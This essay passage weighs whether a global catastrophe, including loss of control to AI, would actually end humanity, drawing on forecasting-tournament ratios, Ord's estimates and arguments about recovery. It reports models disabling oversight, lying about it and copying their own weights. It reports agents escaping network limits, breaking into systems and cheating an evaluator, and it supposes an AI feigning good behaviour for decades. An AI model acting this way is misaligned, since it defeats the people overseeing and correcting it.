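Governments and companies now have practical reasons to keep people healthy and fed, because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. Those reasons would weaken if machines filled most of these roles. Someone who lived on wages could then lose their income and, without help, their food. But a farmer who grew enough to eat would not starve because a city government no longer needed voters. For everyone to die, the systems that people no longer controlled would also have to take the farmer's land or water, or make the climate unlivable. For extinction, control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable food supply, therefore matters more than control of the AI itself, though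 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that discussions usually concern the AI.

The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a related idea from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until one critical event causes an irreversible collapse. Such weakening would make a global catastrophe more likely, but the scattered survivors would have about the same chance of surviving as after any other collapse, unless the AI systems kept working and expanding.

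A slow loss of control would leave plenty of time to respond. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide, and is developing audits to measure this. But time only helps if people act. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe a possible AI that leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that extinction, whether fast or slow, could be more likely than not. That seems too confident, because very few of the steps between losing influence and extinction have any evidence behind them yet.

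### Whether an AI could do without people

AI runs on chips, electricity and cooling, which depend on mines, factories, ships and millions of skilled workers. An AI that killed those workers too early would soon stop running. RAND researchers write that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This is probably the best practical reason to doubt that AI could cause human extinction in the near future.

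People are also working to remove this protection. Companies want robots that can do factory and repair work, because human labour is expensive. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks generally capable robots may not be far off, and that until then an AI could hire people to do the work or trick them into doing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that if production needs even one task that only humans can do, the whole economy depends on that task, however much of the rest is automated.

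A bottleneck like this protects the species better than it protects most people. If an AI needed 50 million technicians, it would have no practical reason to keep the other 8 billion people alive, but 50 million is far more than enough to prevent extinction. An AI with long-term goals might also wait, behaving well for decades while people built the robots that would replace them. RAND's fourth requirement would then be met before anyone knew there was a reason to worry.

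This affects how much time people would have to respond. If the AI still depended on human industry, they could cut the power to its data centres or stop supplying parts. An AI that had copied itself to many places and ran its own power stations would be much harder to stop. Humanity's ability to organise, which rats and goats lack, is therefore most useful early on, but only if people notice the problem. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

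### What AI could do by late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. One copied what it took to be its own code and parameters to a new server. But models still failed basic steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing identity checks to rent computers, and they often lost track of long tasks.

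Some of that is already out of date. The report says the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would nearly triple between February and December. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that AI was not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, so it is not an independent assessment.

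Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

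Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment all came together in a real system. The panel warns that stopping the agents involved doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, though it doesn't predict a severe loss of control. Two days after the brief came out, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions.

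The incident is stronger evidence for some of RAND's four requirements than for others. It is good evidence that training can produce agents with aims their makers didn't intend, but these agents were trying to cheat on tasks, which is very far from trying to kill anyone. It is also evidence that agents can conceal what they are doing, although investigators did find out. It provides less evidence that an AI could persuade large numbers of people to help with something terrible. The agents also broke into computers, which is a possible first step towards controlling physical systems such as power grids or factories, but they didn't control any such systems.

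The incident provides no evidence that an AI could keep running without people, because the agents ran in data centres that human staff powered and repaired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven kinds of capability relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and self-replication. None of them involves mining metal, making chips or mending a power line, so an AI could have all seven and still need people to keep it running. People could therefore lose control of an AI well before it was able to survive human extinction. During that time they might still have some power over it, if they recognised what had happened and could agree to use that power.

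## What this changes in estimates of existential risk

Anyone who estimates the risk of human extinction has to judge how likely a global catastrophe is to lead to extinction. This probability is the last factor in the three-stage formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, and the adaptability argument is a reason to think it is small. Few people publish a figure for it, but we can calculate one when the same group has forecast both catastrophe and extinction.

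### Dividing one forecast by another

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts between June and October 2022. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chance that each of several causes would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated the chance that each would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the tournament counted as extinction.

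Nearly any disaster that leaves so few people must first have killed a tenth of humanity, so:

P(extinction, given catastrophe) ≈ P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The table applies this to median forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the nuclear and AI forecasts in separate posts. The pathogen forecasts come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

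| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
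| | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The last column is rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the forecasters' individual ratios. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 4% and 1%, and the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 2% and 0.5% respectively. The medians give a ratio of 12.5%, but two of the three think a catastrophe would lead to extinction half the time.

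Still, the ratios help show where the two groups disagree. Nuclear experts gave extinction a probability 7.4 times as high as superforecasters did. They thought a catastrophe twice as likely, and extinction 3.7 times as likely if one happened. The gap on AI was similar, nearly eightfold, but most of it came from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen, and the groups were fairly close on whether anyone would survive one. On engineered pathogens, their extinction estimates differed a hundredfold, including a 27-fold difference in the chance that a catastrophe would leave no survivors. The pathogen comparison is fragile because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

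Even the superforecasters were much less confident than Luke Oman that some people would survive a nuclear war. Their forecasts imply about a 1 in 54 chance of extinction if there is a nuclear catastrophe, while Oman put the chance at 1 in 10,000 at worst for a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. Part of the difference may be that the forecasts counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, while Oman thought 1,000 might be enough to continue the species.

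The ratios also rise with time. For AI, the superforecasters' figures imply a 1% chance of extinction given a catastrophe by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. The superforecasters may have expected later AI to be better at reaching survivors, but the ratios may also differ because people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

Many forecasters had already taken adaptability into account. In their written arguments, they mention the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands as unlikely nuclear targets, and the millions of people who live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Somebody who lowers the 0.38% estimate for AI because people live on remote islands is counting the same consideration twice.

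### How far to trust the forecasts

Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages, which is the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

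About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuading others, changed few minds in either group.

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views of long-run risk. The results are a good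 reason to distrust the superforecasters' timetable for AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe that AI caused.

The institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The published results give no figure for extinction. If extinction were still 18% to 25% as likely as catastrophe, as in the 2022 estimates, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply a 1.8% to 2.5% chance of extinction. But AI that could do all physical work would no longer depend on human labour, so the 2022 ratios may be too low for rapid progress.

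### Toby Ord's figures and the charge of exaggeration

The best-known estimates of existential risk are Ord's, from *The Precipice* (2020). They cover the following century.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
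| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figures include outcomes with survivors, so they are not directly comparable with the tournament's. His estimates also already account for human resilience. Ord doubts that a nuclear winter would end civilisation everywhere, since New Zealand, for example, could probably survive one with much of its technology intact. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude" and are not precise or completely objective.

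In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because of progress on emissions and because extreme warming now looked less likely. He judged that nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He considered the news on pandemics mixed, since COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

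The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such figures are far too high and has argued this in a long series of posts. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (2023) disputes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord's case relies partly on biotechnology becoming cheap enough that one of the rare people who want to kill everyone might get hold of it. Thorstad objects that this evidence makes a dangerous outbreak more plausible but falls far short of supporting the 1 in 30 estimate. A separate argument is needed to get from a terrible pandemic to one that nobody survives or from which humanity never recovers.

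That objection seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't establish a specific lower estimate. Critics have replied that Thorstad's claim about what most experts believe relies on a handful of panels and papers. The tournament's results partly support both sides. Its biorisk experts put the risk of extinction from pathogens at about 1%, a third of Ord's estimate, which covers a broader outcome than extinction. The superforecasters put it at 0.012%, nearly 300 times lower than Ord's estimate.

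*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a post from June 2026, argues that when someone estimates many uncertain risks and then concentrates on the largest, those estimates will tend to have the biggest upward errors. Suppose ten risks are equally small, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then usually be about 35 times too high. This bias is real, but its size depends on how large the errors are and whether the estimator has already corrected for it. We also can't tell from it which of Ord's figures is wrong. The disagreement is wider still over AI, where James Fodor, who wrote *Critical review of The Precipice*, put the risk at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

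### What AI researchers were asked

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The survey asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Newspapers often report the resulting 5% figure as the chance of human extinction, leaving out disempowerment. The 2024 preprint sets out three versions of the question: one about AI advances in general, one about a failure to control AI, and one limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent answered only one.

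Researchers' median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. For the general version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. About 15% of the researchers invited took part. That could have skewed the results towards worried people, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, reports that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

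Because the survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, the adaptability argument can lower these answers only so far. Suppose a researcher's 5% consists of 1% for extinction and 4% for permanent disempowerment. If that researcher became certain that some people would always survive, the answer should fall only to 4%, and even that assumes the survivors wouldn't be permanently disempowered. The survey doesn't show how respondents divided their totals.

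Grace ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The 2026 paper reports a median of around 50% on a similar question put to the audience at a public event at Harvard, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk from AI are a poor sample of researchers.

### Catastrophes with survivors

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. If e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, and f is the chance that any survivors permanently lose most of humanity's potential, then:

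P(existential catastrophe, given global catastrophe) = e + (1 − e) × f

If the adaptability argument persuades someone to lower e from 10% to 0.1%, the total falls from 10.9% to 1.1% when f is 1%, but only from 37% to about 30% when f is 30%. For someone who expects survivors in nearly every case, the total depends almost entirely on what would happen to those survivors.

Permanent loss of control to AI, which people might survive, could make f high, and so could a lasting tyranny. Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the subjects rebelled or a foreign power intervened. A world government with automated surveillance and police might face none of these threats. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next 1,000 years and lasting at least 1,000 more. Humanity's spread across many countries would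 hinder both an AI takeover and the rise of such a government. Once one was established, though, human adaptability could even help the tyranny last, because people can get used to living under very bad governments.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

The survivors of a collapse might also be free but never rebuild an industrial society. William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Even if 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, more than were alive when farming began. They would have crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed, a great deal of usable metal, and libraries all over the world. People in several regions invented farming independently, which suggests it wasn't a lucky accident.

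The evidence that survivors could industrialise again is weaker, since industrialisation began only once and then spread by copying. MacAskill's greatest worry here is coal. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and much of the most accessible coal is gone. About a trillion tonnes of known reserves remain. If survivors could reach only 1% of that, it would last them more than 160 years at Britain's 1850 mining rate of about 60 million tonnes a year. They could also use hydropower, or smelt iron with charcoal as some Brazilian companies do today. Scrap metal from ruined cities would save them much of the energy needed to refine ore. Depleted fuel would probably slow a recovery and might limit its scale, but it doesn't look like it would make one impossible. MacAskill considers the risk another reason to leave coal in the ground.

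Knowledge is harder to assess. A survivor who knows that germs cause disease, or that steam can drive an engine, is far ahead of anyone in 1600. But nobody can learn a toolmaker's feel for materials from a manual, because it takes years of practice, and files on a dead server can't be read. At the growth rate of early farmers, a small population would take centuries to become large again, much longer than any living expert could wait to train a successor in a specialised trade. Survivors would have to preserve the knowledge in books, and later generations would have to rebuild the skills from them.

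Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" treats a collapse that people never recover from as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Luke Kemp is more pessimistic than MacAskill about what a modern collapse would be like. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that many ordinary people were better off after ancient empires fell, because they could go back to farming without paying tribute. But today most people depend on systems they couldn't replace, rulers trying to hold on to power would have nuclear weapons, and the climate would be changing faster than it did in most earlier collapses.

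MacAskill and Kemp can both be right, because a collapse might be horrific for several generations and still be followed by recovery a thousand years later. However, past recoveries are limited evidence for either view, because a worldwide collapse would leave no neighbours to learn from. When the western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople, Persia and China kept going, and later Europeans learned from their neighbours.

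### Two disasters in a row

In the earlier case of 80 separate groups, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out in a disaster, all 80 die out only about one time in 4,600. But if recovery is slow, a second disaster could strike while humanity is still weak.

Suppose an equally severe disaster follows before the remaining groups can spread out again. Each original group has a 10% chance of surviving the first disaster and a 10% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1%. The chance that no group survives both is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If humanity had time to grow back to 80 groups in between, the combined risk of extinction would be about 1 in 2,300.

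| | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| One disaster | 0.02% |
| Two disasters, with full recovery in between | 0.04% |
| Two disasters, with no recovery in between | 45% |

If the first disaster has a 10% chance of happening and the second has a 10% chance of following before recovery, the pair adds about 0.45% to the risk of extinction. The first disaster alone adds only 0.002%. An estimate that considers each cause separately would miss almost all of this risk.

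The calculation probably exaggerates the danger in two ways. Groups that survive a first disaster are often the ones with the best food, shelter or isolation, and the same advantages might save them again. For example, eight of the 80 groups might survive both disasters because they live on islands that neither could reach. A collapse would also make some later disasters less likely, since survivors without laboratories couldn't engineer a virus.

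But one disaster can also cause the next. In 2013, Seth Baum and colleagues described a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic stops governments from spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to hold down global temperatures. The particles would fall out within a few years, and decades of suppressed warming would follow rapidly, while the survivors were trying to farm without fuel or fertiliser.

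The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1%, but their separate medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events other than disease add up to only 0.47%. The difference could be risk from combined disasters or from causes the tournament didn't list. It could also be a statistical artifact, because the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

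### The last one per cent

How much worse extinction would be than near-extinction is partly a moral question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation has existed for only a few thousand years and the Earth could stay habitable for at least a billion more.

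With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill another 80 million. If only present lives count, the first loss is 99 times as bad as the second. But if the 80 million survivors recovered and their descendants kept up a population of 1 billion for a million years, each living to 80, there would be 12.5 trillion future lives, nearly 1,600 times the number killed in the 99% war.

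Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess in a 2019 study. Fewer than a quarter of participants judged extinction uniquely bad in the way Parfit did, but about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and extremely good future. Many people therefore seem to share Parfit's judgement once they picture that future, but they don't picture it unprompted.

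Other people reject the weighting even after thinking about the future. On person-affecting views in ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who are never born don't miss anything. In 2017, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns made the related argument that causing extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who already exist. Parfit also raised the main objection to such views, which is that our choices affect who is born. If we ruin the climate, the people of 2300 may owe their existence to the policies that ruined it. A strict person-affecting view then implies that we have wronged none of them, which is hard to believe. Someone can also give future people full weight and still doubt that extinction is so much worse, for example because they expect more suffering than happiness in the future.

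In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but questions how many there would be. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to last about (1 − r)/r further centuries. That is 999 centuries if r is 1 in 1,000, but five if r is 1 in 6. If the risk is high, surviving this century is therefore less valuable, unless the risk later falls. Ord thinks it could fall a long way if humanity learns to manage its new technologies, but Thorstad finds the arguments for this unconvincing.

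How much the adaptability argument matters depends heavily on which of these moral views one holds. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%. Suppose human resilience meant that each of those extinctions instead killed 99% of people, leaving 80 million survivors. Counting only people alive now, that would save about 59,000 expected lives, compared with the at least 32 million expected deaths implied by the same forecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe. If the 12.5 trillion future lives count as well, the same change would be worth more than 9 billion expected lives.
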